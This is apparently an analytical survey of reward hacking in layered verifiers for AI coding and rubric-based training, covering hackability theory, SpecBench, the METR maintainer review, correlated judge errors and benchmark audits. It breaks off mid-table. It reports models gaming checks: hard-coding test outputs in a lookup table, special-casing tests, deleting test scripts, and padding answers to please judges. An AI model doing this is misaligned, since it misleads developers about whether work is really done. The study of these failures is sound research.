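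The opposite design lets a model overturn a mechanical check's rejection. In *TinyV* (2025), a small model re-examines mathematics answers that a rule-based checker has rejected and restores those it considers correct. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct mathematics answers on average, but also that fine-tuning model-based verifiers for accuracy made them vulnerable to hacking.

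Rescue also reverses the guarantee that comes with requiring every check to pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that if either check can accept an answer alone, adding a judge cannot reduce false acceptances and may increase them. Suppose that 60 of 100 patches are correct, and that the tests reject 6 correct patches and 36 faulty ones. A judge that approves 80% of correct code and 20% of faulty code would restore about 5 of the correct patches and let in about 7 of the faulty ones. In training, the number of faulty patches let in would probably grow, because a model could learn what the judge approves and earn reward for code that fails the tests.

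## The case that the gap lies in the specification and only moves

A more pessimistic view is that layering checks can't close the specification gap, because the gap comes from what nobody has written down. The argument has three steps:

1. Every check stands in for an intention that nobody has stated in full.
2. Adding a check writes down one more part of that intention.
3. Optimisation raises the score wherever it can. A model that no longer gains by neglecting the newly written part may still gain by neglecting whatever remains unwritten.

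In the login task, suppose the developer starts with tests of the password field and then adds the check that the security log records a blocked login. A patch could satisfy the new check by writing every rejected password into the log in plain text. No check forbids this, so the gap has moved from the login routine to the log, which the patch did not need to touch before the new check was added.

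In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team explains why developers can't write everything down at the start. People often don't know everything they expect until they see work that violates it, and they can't easily list such violations in advance. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes a similar problem in benchmarks built from open-source projects. Contributors could settle details in long exchanges with maintainers, so the issue description, merged code and tests don't always match.

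It is less clear how much of the gap consists of unstated wishes. The Qwen Team used a model to label more than half a million exchanges between the company's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of the negative messages and misunderstandings for 21.1%. Many of the negative messages were therefore probably about failures to do what the engineer had asked.

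### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made part of this argument precise. They compare a proxy reward, which training uses, with the true reward, which measures what the developer wants. A policy is a complete way of behaving, and J is the total reward that a policy earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are any two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

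J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room has some value to the owner, and the proxy gives one point for each clean room on a list.

| Value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Rooms that earn a point | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Attic | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | Attic, bedroom | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | Kitchen | No |
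| 1, 1.5, 3 | Attic, kitchen | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | Attic, bedroom, kitchen | Yes |

(The cases with points for only the kitchen, or for the attic and kitchen, aren't in the paper but follow from the same definition.)

When the three rooms are equally valuable and only the attic earns a point, cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. Giving a point for the bedroom as well fixes this. When the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together, adding rooms has the opposite effect. A reward for the kitchen alone never reverses the owner's preferences. But if each of the three rooms earns a point, a clean attic and bedroom (2 points, worth 2.5 to the owner) score higher than a clean kitchen (1 point, worth 3). So an extra check can make a reward hackable if its weight is wrong, even when it accurately measures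 something the owner wants.

The robot in the table always behaves the same way, but language models choose their words partly at random, which makes the condition much harder to meet. In the second row, where the attic and bedroom earn points, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.5 points on average for work worth 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns nothing for work worth 1, so this pair of rewards is hackable once the robot can act at random.

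Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically, provided that the policies include every random mixture of actions and neither reward is the same for all policies. Considering only policies with close to the best possible score doesn't avoid the problem.

A composite verifier used in training combines its checks into a single reward, so the theorem applies however many checks it contains. No realistic set of tests, linters and judges will rank every possible policy exactly as the developer would, so the combined score will disagree with the developer about at least one pair of policies.

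However, the theorem establishes much less than the pessimistic argument requires. It shows that a misranked pair exists, but not that training will find it. A composite with one trivial misranking counts as hackable, just like one with thousands of serious ones. The definition even counts excellent behaviour that the proxy scores badly, which a model is unlikely to discover by raising its score. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and state that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The Qwen Team nevertheless cites their paper to support the claim that sustained optimisation inevitably leads to reward hacking.

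The theory is more encouraging for a finite set of policies. If at least two of them behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Choosing among 26 finished patches is a finite problem of this kind, but the result doesn't give the developer a method for building such a proxy.

A less strict definition, from Laidlaw and others (2024), comes closer to what developers worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents it, the proxy must first correlate with the true reward for some reference policy, such as the model before training. It is then hackable if

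J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

Fully optimising the proxy leaves the developer worse off than before. An extra check can prevent that even if the verifier is still imperfect.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) defends a stronger version of the pessimistic view. It applies an economics result from Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. The paper adds that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because the number of qualities worth checking grows with the combinations of tools, while developers add checks at most in proportion to the number of tools. For example, 10 tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, so a developer who writes five tests per tool could cover every pair with 10 tools but only about a tenth of the pairs with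 100. The paper concludes that the severity of hacking increases without bound. But it takes the growth in qualities as an axiom, and many combinations of tools may never interact in a way that matters.

### Scalable, faithful and robust

The Qwen Team judges verifiers by three criteria. A verifier is scalable if it can produce verdicts cheaply enough for training, faithful if the verdicts reflect what the user really intended, and robust if they remain reliable on unusual inputs and against a model that is learning to exploit them. In the team's assessment, each common kind of check meets two of the three:

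| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No, they cover a thin layer of the intention | Relatively |
| Model judges | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit them |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and the entries for model judges are generous given how easily a comment could mislead some of them.

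A composite is better than either check alone because, as the table shows, tests make up for the judge's lack of robustness, and the judge is faithful to the developer's intent where tests cover little. But even if a patch must pass both, the composite is robust only for the small part of the intended behaviour that the tests cover. Everything else the developer wanted still depends on the judge, and a model that can mislead the judge can neglect those requirements.

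A developer might try to fill the remaining gap by giving the judge more detailed instructions. The Qwen Team found a limit to this when it built a judge for whole code repositories that models had written from a description. The judge scored up to four attempts at each of 104 tasks, and the team recorded how often its favourite was also the attempt that did best on the original project's tests:

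| Version of the instructions | Main change | Best attempt chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the code instead of only reading it | 57.9% |
| 2 | Test the whole program, not only single functions | 63.9% |
| 3 | Don't repair the code or excuse its failures | 62.4% |
| 4 | Read only the parts of the code that matter | 67.4% |
| 5 | Long lists of forbidden commands and further rules | 59.6% |

The third change was needed because the judge had sometimes fixed bugs in the code before grading it. The fifth version had the most rules and did worse than the fourth on most measures, although its overall ranking of the attempts was almost as good. The team thinks the judge struggled to follow so many instructions at once, so a more capable judge might benefit from the longer list. The experiment also used tests as the standard, and the team considers tests an incomplete measure of intention.

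The team concludes from this that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and that developers must keep rebuilding the verifier alongside the model. It gives two reasons. First, a stronger model may learn to exploit the verifier. This happened in the team's web-development training, where models wrote longer and longer code to get higher scores from judges that only read the source and looked at screenshots. Second, the verifier may stop distinguishing good work from better work. If every attempt passes, GRPO provides no learning signal, even if the model hasn't cheated.

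The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This obstacle is separate from unwritten intentions, since it applies even to a perfectly written requirement. The theorem doesn't prevent a developer from proving that a particular program meets the requirement.

### A better judge for the same rubric

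If the gap moves, then after a developer repairs one part of a verifier, faults should appear in a part the repair didn't touch. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to this with medical and scientific questions. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

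To find the judges' mistakes, the team had three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) mark the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals during training, the team took the criteria that the model being trained had just begun to earn credit for and calculated the share, by weight, that all three rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

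A better judge therefore removed most of the mistakes in applying the rubric. The team then asked whether the answers had actually improved. For the medical model trained with the strong judge, the three newer models compared its answers with those of the original model. With the rubric in front of them, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities:

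| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The same three models reached opposite conclusions, so the difference comes from the rubric and not from the skill of the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify almost 13,000 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or other undesirable content. During training, the model went from satisfying 27.6% of the items that reward content to 42.5%, while its share of the avoidance items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. By a rough calculation from these averages, the model gained 13.4 percentage points of reward for added content and lost 0.2 for undesirable content.

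A perfect judge would have given almost the same reward. It would still mark only the criteria on the list, and an answer that failed every criterion of the second kind would lose at most 8.6% of the available reward. The imbalance is also hard to avoid, because an expert writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain but not all the ways an answer could be misleading.

These results don't transfer directly to code. The verifier was a single judge with a rubric and no tests, and a wrong statement in a medical answer doesn't cause a crash that a test could detect. Rubrics for code can also give more weight to what a patch must avoid. For example, Raghavendra and colleagues gave one of their four groups of criteria to integrity, which includes not weakening the tests.

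It is also uncertain whether the trained model was worse. Language models judged it worse, and the team compared those models with human experts only on marking individual criteria. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training. The evidence about the cause is correlational. Answers became longer and contained more false claims as the model satisfied more of the content criteria, but the team didn't retrain the model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem disappeared. The team trained each configuration only once.

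The study supports the first half of the claim, that the gap lies in the specification. Once the judge applied the rubric well, the remaining fault lay in what the rubric left out. But the strong judge also reduced the loss in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. These figures come from a comparison of all four runs, which gives a slightly different medical figure from the table.

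### Tests of single features

For code, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far passing tests can overstate the quality of a program. Their benchmark has 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole system from a written specification. The smallest is a parser for the JSON data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating system kernel with about 110,000. The agent can see and run one set of tests, which mostly exercise single features. Held-out tests then combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, and a held-out test might require one query that does all three. The measure is

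gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The reference solutions pass both sets, and the held-out tests require nothing that the specification doesn't already demand.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests whatever model they used, but their results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points. Larger systems had larger gaps. The worst gap was 21 points among tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile, a level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The team attributes the larger gaps to the number of possible interactions between features, which grows much faster than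 the number of tests of single features. The argument about agents with many tools uses the same reasoning, but here there is some data to support it.

In the most extreme case, an agent writing a C compiler stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a table and looked them up. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure compared candidates only on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

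Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces failed when a query needed them to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. The team counts this as reward hacking too, since the program fits the tests better than the specification. But some of the gap may exist because a coherent system is harder to build than its parts, and an agent that tried honestly and failed would have the same score.

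Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside the benchmark, under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against more than 900 test programs widely used to validate compilers, and it passed them all. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In almost all the failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. It did so because the 900 programs check only that valid code runs correctly.

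This example shows an ambiguity in the claim that the gap lies in the specification. The rules of C require a compiler to reject such programs, so the requirement was written down but untested. By design, every held-out test in SpecBench also covers a requirement that was written down but untested. A developer can close this part of the gap by going through the specification and adding the missing tests. That method misses only expectations that appear in no document, such as keeping rejected passwords out of the log, and SpecBench doesn't measure those.

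### What maintainers reject

METR's review of AI-written patches comes closer to measuring unwritten expectations, because the reviewers were maintainers, who know what they want from their projects. The patches came from five models and covered 95 issues in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a patch.

METR divides the models' scores by 68%, the approval rate for 47 human-written patches. If maintainers would merge a model's solutions to 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

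The low approval rate for human patches is a problem for any theory that compares a verifier with one true intention. Part of the gap exists because people disagree or their standards change, and no verifier could match everyone's standards at once. The disagreement was mostly about finishing touches, since maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. When METR applied the same lower bar to the AI patches, their scores were still only about half of what the tests suggested.

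The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, the overall acceptance rate barely rose, but many failures were now due to poor code quality alone rather than failed tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. The faults did move towards less serious ones, but because the models changed, since the tests were the same throughout.

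The study also has limits as evidence about verifiers. The maintainers had no access to test or linter results, so a linter might have raised some of their objections. Each model had one attempt and no feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems.

Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, is more relaxed about the result in The Decoder's news report *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could complete tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by maintainers. Becker points out that models make up such a difference quickly if their capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, a sixfold difference would take roughly 8 to 16 months. But by then the models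 would also do better on the tests, so the tests could still overstate their abilities by as much as before. METR found weak signs that the difference was growing by 9.6 points a year, but this trend depended on which models METR included.

### Measuring whether the gap shrinks

Nothing in the three-step argument shows that the gap keeps its size. To claim that it only moves, a researcher would have to measure how much harm the faulty outputs do before and after adding a check. One simple measure is

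size of the gap = sum, over all kinds of fault, of (share of accepted outputs with the fault × cost of the fault)

Suppose that 20% of the patches that pass the tests break a feature, with a severity of 10 each, so the gap is 2.0. After the developer adds a judge, 5% of the accepted patches break a feature and another 30% contain awkward code, with a severity of 1 each. The gap is now 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. A larger share of accepted patches has a fault, and most of the faults are of a new kind, but the gap has shrunk by more than half.

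Skalse and colleagues suggest similar refinements to their own definition. A researcher could ignore pairs of policies whose true values are almost equal, or count how many pairs the proxy puts in the wrong order and how likely training is to encounter them. With such a measure, adding a check could reduce hackability without eliminating it.

The available experimental results are mixed. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features and left the held-out tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for one database, but the database has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, which the team attributes to conflicting demands on tightly connected code. On several other tasks, it barely changed.

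The gap is the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests, so harder visible tests can narrow it by lowering the first rate, even if the program is no better. A compiler that fails every test, for example, has a gap of zero. The held-out pass rate would be a better measure of whether the extra tests helped.

The effort an exploit takes also matters. The lookup table succeeded because the visible test programs never changed. If the search had scored each candidate on fresh programs, the table would have scored close to zero, and the genuine compiler that passed 43% of the held-out tests would have beaten it. The agent could still have looked for other shortcuts, but a shortcut that works on programs it has never seen has to implement much of what a real compiler does.

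More optimisation can also widen a gap that looked small at first. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents spent up to 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score measured each program alone, and the hidden one measured whether it sped up the training of a complete model. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of this gap may come from honest work on parts that had little effect on the total running time.

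Stronger models don't necessarily widen the gap. In SpecBench, they had smaller gaps because they did better on the held-out tests. The Qwen Team's warning that better models outgrow their verifiers concerns a different situation, in which a model learns from the verifier's mistakes over many updates. The agents in SpecBench used the tests to revise a program and weren't trained on the results. Stronger models also help developers. OpenAI reports that flaws in evaluations are easier to detect than they were a short time ago, so a developer may be able to find and fix a gap before a model in training learns to exploit it.

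## Do the checks fail on the same outputs?

The four views disagree on three questions of fact: whether the checks' errors overlap, whether static checks that take little compute add information, and whether the gains from combining checks persist through training. Overlap matters most to the view that different checks catch errors the others miss. If the gap lies in the specification, as another view holds, the errors should overlap a lot, because tests, rubrics and judges often start from the same incomplete description of the task.

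### What overlap costs

Suppose that the tests pass 20% of faulty patches, a model judge passes 10%, and a patch has to satisfy both. If the errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of faulty patches get through. If they are correlated, the share is

share passing both = a × b + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

where a and b are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the misses. With these rates the square root is 0.12, so each 0.1 of correlation lets through another 1.2% of faulty patches.

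| Correlation | Faulty patches that pass both | Share of the tests' misses that the judge also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.67 (the maximum) | 10% | 50% |

The last column matters most because the judge has to catch the faulty code that passes the tests. A judge that misses only 10% of all faulty code may miss 40% of the faulty code that has passed the tests. The correlation can't exceed 0.67 here because at that point the tests miss every faulty patch that the judge misses, so they catch no faulty patches that the judge doesn't.

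Some correlation is likely even if the checks have nothing in common, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose that half of the faults are obvious and both checks always catch them. Of the subtle half, the tests miss 40% and the judge misses 20%, independently of each other. The overall miss rates are then 20% and 10%, but 4% of faulty patches pass both checks, twice the 2% expected if the misses were independent across all faults.

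Fewer correct patches are lost when the checks wrongly reject the same ones. If three checks wrongly reject 5%, 5% and 10% of correct patches and their errors are independent, together they reject 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 19%. If their errors overlap as much as possible, they reject only 10%, and if their errors never overlap, they reject 20%. Independent errors, which are very good for catching faulty work, are therefore close to the worst case for keeping correct work.

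How far a developer can trust an accepted patch also depends on what share of the attempts were correct. Suppose the third check catches nothing that the other two miss, so the verifier passes 81% of correct patches and 2% of faulty ones (or 8%, if the correlation is 0.5). If only 1 attempt in 100 is correct, then at the 2% rate the verifier accepts an average of 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198 faulty patches and 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.0081 correct ones per attempt, so about 71% of accepted patches are wrong.

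| Attempts that are correct | Accepted work that is wrong, independent errors | Accepted work that is wrong, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 47% |
| 1% | 71% | 91% |

The same verifier can therefore be reliable on easy tasks and nearly useless on hard ones. But developers are most likely to generate many attempts and rely on a verifier to find the good one when the task is hard.

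### Programs written independently

Software engineers ran into the problem of overlapping errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference version.

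Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have coincided on only about 127. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs. Keeping the programmers apart didn't prevent this, since the shared faults the researchers first analysed all involved programs from both universities.

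Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. A program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. One of several possible explanations Knight and Leveson offer is that compilers and tests may catch most of the random slips, so the faults that survive are disproportionately misconceptions that many people share. A judge that runs after the tests in a composite verifier would likewise receive mostly difficult cases.

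The experiment was controversial, and Knight and Leveson later defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original conclusion, based on one small application, was only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence suggest.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Combinations of five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 failed on the same input in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

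Voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three that voted failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have removed nearly all of the failures. A rough calculation from the same figures gives about 0.3 failures for a group of three in that case.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The remaining groups averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program, probably because two of the three programs had the same bug and outvoted the third. Adding a redundant check may similarly either remove a fault completely or do nothing.

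Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who wrote that specification, thought ambiguity caused none of the shared faults in their own experiment. The newer result gives the specification view some support, though a requirement that is clear but hard is not a gap in the specification.

These programs voted on an answer, whereas a composite verifier usually combines different kinds of checks, any of which can reject the code. The closest parallel to the voting programs is a panel of judges, or a set of tests whose expected results come from several programs. In either case, appearances aren't enough to establish independence, because two programs can look quite different and still fail on the same input. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore proposes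 measuring differences in the code separately from differences in its failures.

### Shared mistakes among language models

A developer who wants a second opinion might choose a judge from another company, hoping that it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, checked how different the mistakes are, using the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

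| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, and more than 5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. A developer who replaces a judge with a better one from a competitor may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them could be shared with the model that wrote the code.

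Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Suppose the judge errs on half of the questions that the other model gets wrong. If the two models choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the judge accepts 30% of the other model's wrong answers. If its errors were spread randomly among three wrong options, it would accept 17%.

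In the leaderboard data, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. A judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. So when a weak judge reviews a strong coding model, false rejections may be a bigger problem than false acceptances.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given on 14.1% of them.

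Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the problem. They offer only a few wrong options, which are meant to be tempting, while a program can be wrong in many more ways. A judge of code also doesn't have to solve the task, since it can look for a flaw in the solution it has.

Reward models, which are trained to score outputs, can also share errors. Coste and others (2023) found that combining several reward models cautiously, for example by using the lowest score, made their individual errors much harder to exploit. Eisenstein and others (2023) found that such ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the final tuning differed. Some exploits still worked on the whole ensemble because every member made the same kind of error. Both studies looked at scoring text rather than code.

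### Judges and held-out tests on the same programs

Direct evidence about code is thinner. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems along with the tests, and let them edit every file, including the test files. They compared three ways of catching reward hacks:

- Held-out tests, which were a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten.
- A model judge, which read the problem and the finished program but not the tests.
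- A detector for edits to the test files.

People then reviewed the programs that any of these checks had flagged. On the problems with sound tests, the GPT-5 judge caught every confirmed case and wrongly flagged one honest program. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added very little to the judge.

On the problems with sound tests, seven of the programs that Claude Code wrote with Claude Sonnet 4 passed the visible tests through special-casing or a shortcut that didn't solve the problem in general. A shortcut might return 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. Three of the seven also passed the held-out tests, which were a random sample from the same suite and so had the same gaps as the visible ones. The judge could find the shortcuts because it read the programs instead of running them on a few more inputs of the same kind.

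The held-out tests also flagged some honest work. Across all three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, three were shortcuts, three were just too slow, and one missed an unusual case. The last four are false alarms if the goal is to detect cheating, but correct failures if the goal is to decide whether to merge the code.

The judge's two misses came from a problem with an incorrect test. The programs reproduced the wrong answer that the test expected, which probably looked like an honest mistake to a judge that hadn't seen the test. The edit detector had little effect on the correctness verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script several times, but each time its program was correct and had already passed.

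The judge's good result comes from a study in which people reviewed only programs that at least one check had flagged, apart from some spot checks. The study would most likely have counted a hack that got past every check as honest work, so its results can't be used to estimate how many faults all the checks miss. The 308 programs used to compare judges included only 12 confirmed hacks, and the problems were short. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with judges, particularly on SWE-bench.

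*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) found judges much less reliable. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 268 of which contain a reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

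The 63% is a macro F1 score, though the paper describes it in places as the share of hacks found. F1 combines precision and recall, and the macro version averages the F1 for hacked transcripts with the F1 for honest ones. A judge can score low by being too cautious about flagging transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, never flagged an honest transcript but missed many hacks.

Deshpande and colleagues found that the three best judges, each from a different company, agreed with each other on 90.9% of transcripts. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed on 90.1%. Using judges from different companies therefore produced about as much variety as running the same judge again.

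This agreement includes verdicts that were right, so it doesn't directly measure shared errors. But when two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If each judge is wrong on 30% of transcripts and they disagree on 9%, both must be wrong on about 25%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 9%. The 30% is an assumed figure, but with scores this low, the judges must have made many of the same mistakes.

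Judges tended to clear an agent if the user in the transcript had accepted its work, or if the agent had openly admitted a flaw. Any judge that reads the same transcript sees the same reassurance, which may partly explain why judges fail on the same outputs. The agent's confident announcements misled the judge in Jain and colleagues' study in a similar way.

Letting a judge compare transcripts helped much more than changing the judge. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 percentage points when it saw ten transcripts at once, because it could compare suspicious behaviour with normal behaviour. The benefit depends on honest examples, and judges got better at naming the type of hack as the share of honest transcripts in the group rose from 25% to 90%. If a model in training has already learned a hack, most attempts in a group may contain it, and comparison would then help least.

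### How often the tests are wrong

Overlap also matters when the tests themselves are faulty, and OpenAI's two audits of 2026 suggest that this is common even in well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

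| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require details of implementation that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| The tests check extra functionality that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems only. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share could be higher, because the audit started from problems that a capable model often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject correct work but miss tests that accept faulty work.

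In one example, the task is to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws code diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another, the original change to SymPy fixed three separate issues, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

Such faults don't affect all models equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, a web framework. A faulty test can therefore fail a model that solves the task as described and pass one that remembers the original fix.

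OpenAI first used an automated filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks more closely, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review of the flagged tasks, five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter let through, so both figures leave out any faults it missed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports one person's estimate, from an audit of the whole set, that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's figures, which also include tasks that are too easy to pass.

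Frontier models now pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, models must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably come from weak tests, and others from luck or memory.

The opposite error, in which tests accept wrong programs, is easier to study in programming contests, because the contest websites can supply an official verdict. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, built test suites in stages and measured how many of the accepted programs were really correct. They started with inputs that a language model wrote directly, which tend to be small. They then added inputs from generator programs, which can be much larger, and finally inputs designed to break particular flawed solutions, such as a slow brute-force search. TACO, an existing dataset, serves as a comparison:

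| Tests | Qwen 7B, average | Qwen 7B, hardest problems | GPT-4o, hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 63.3% |
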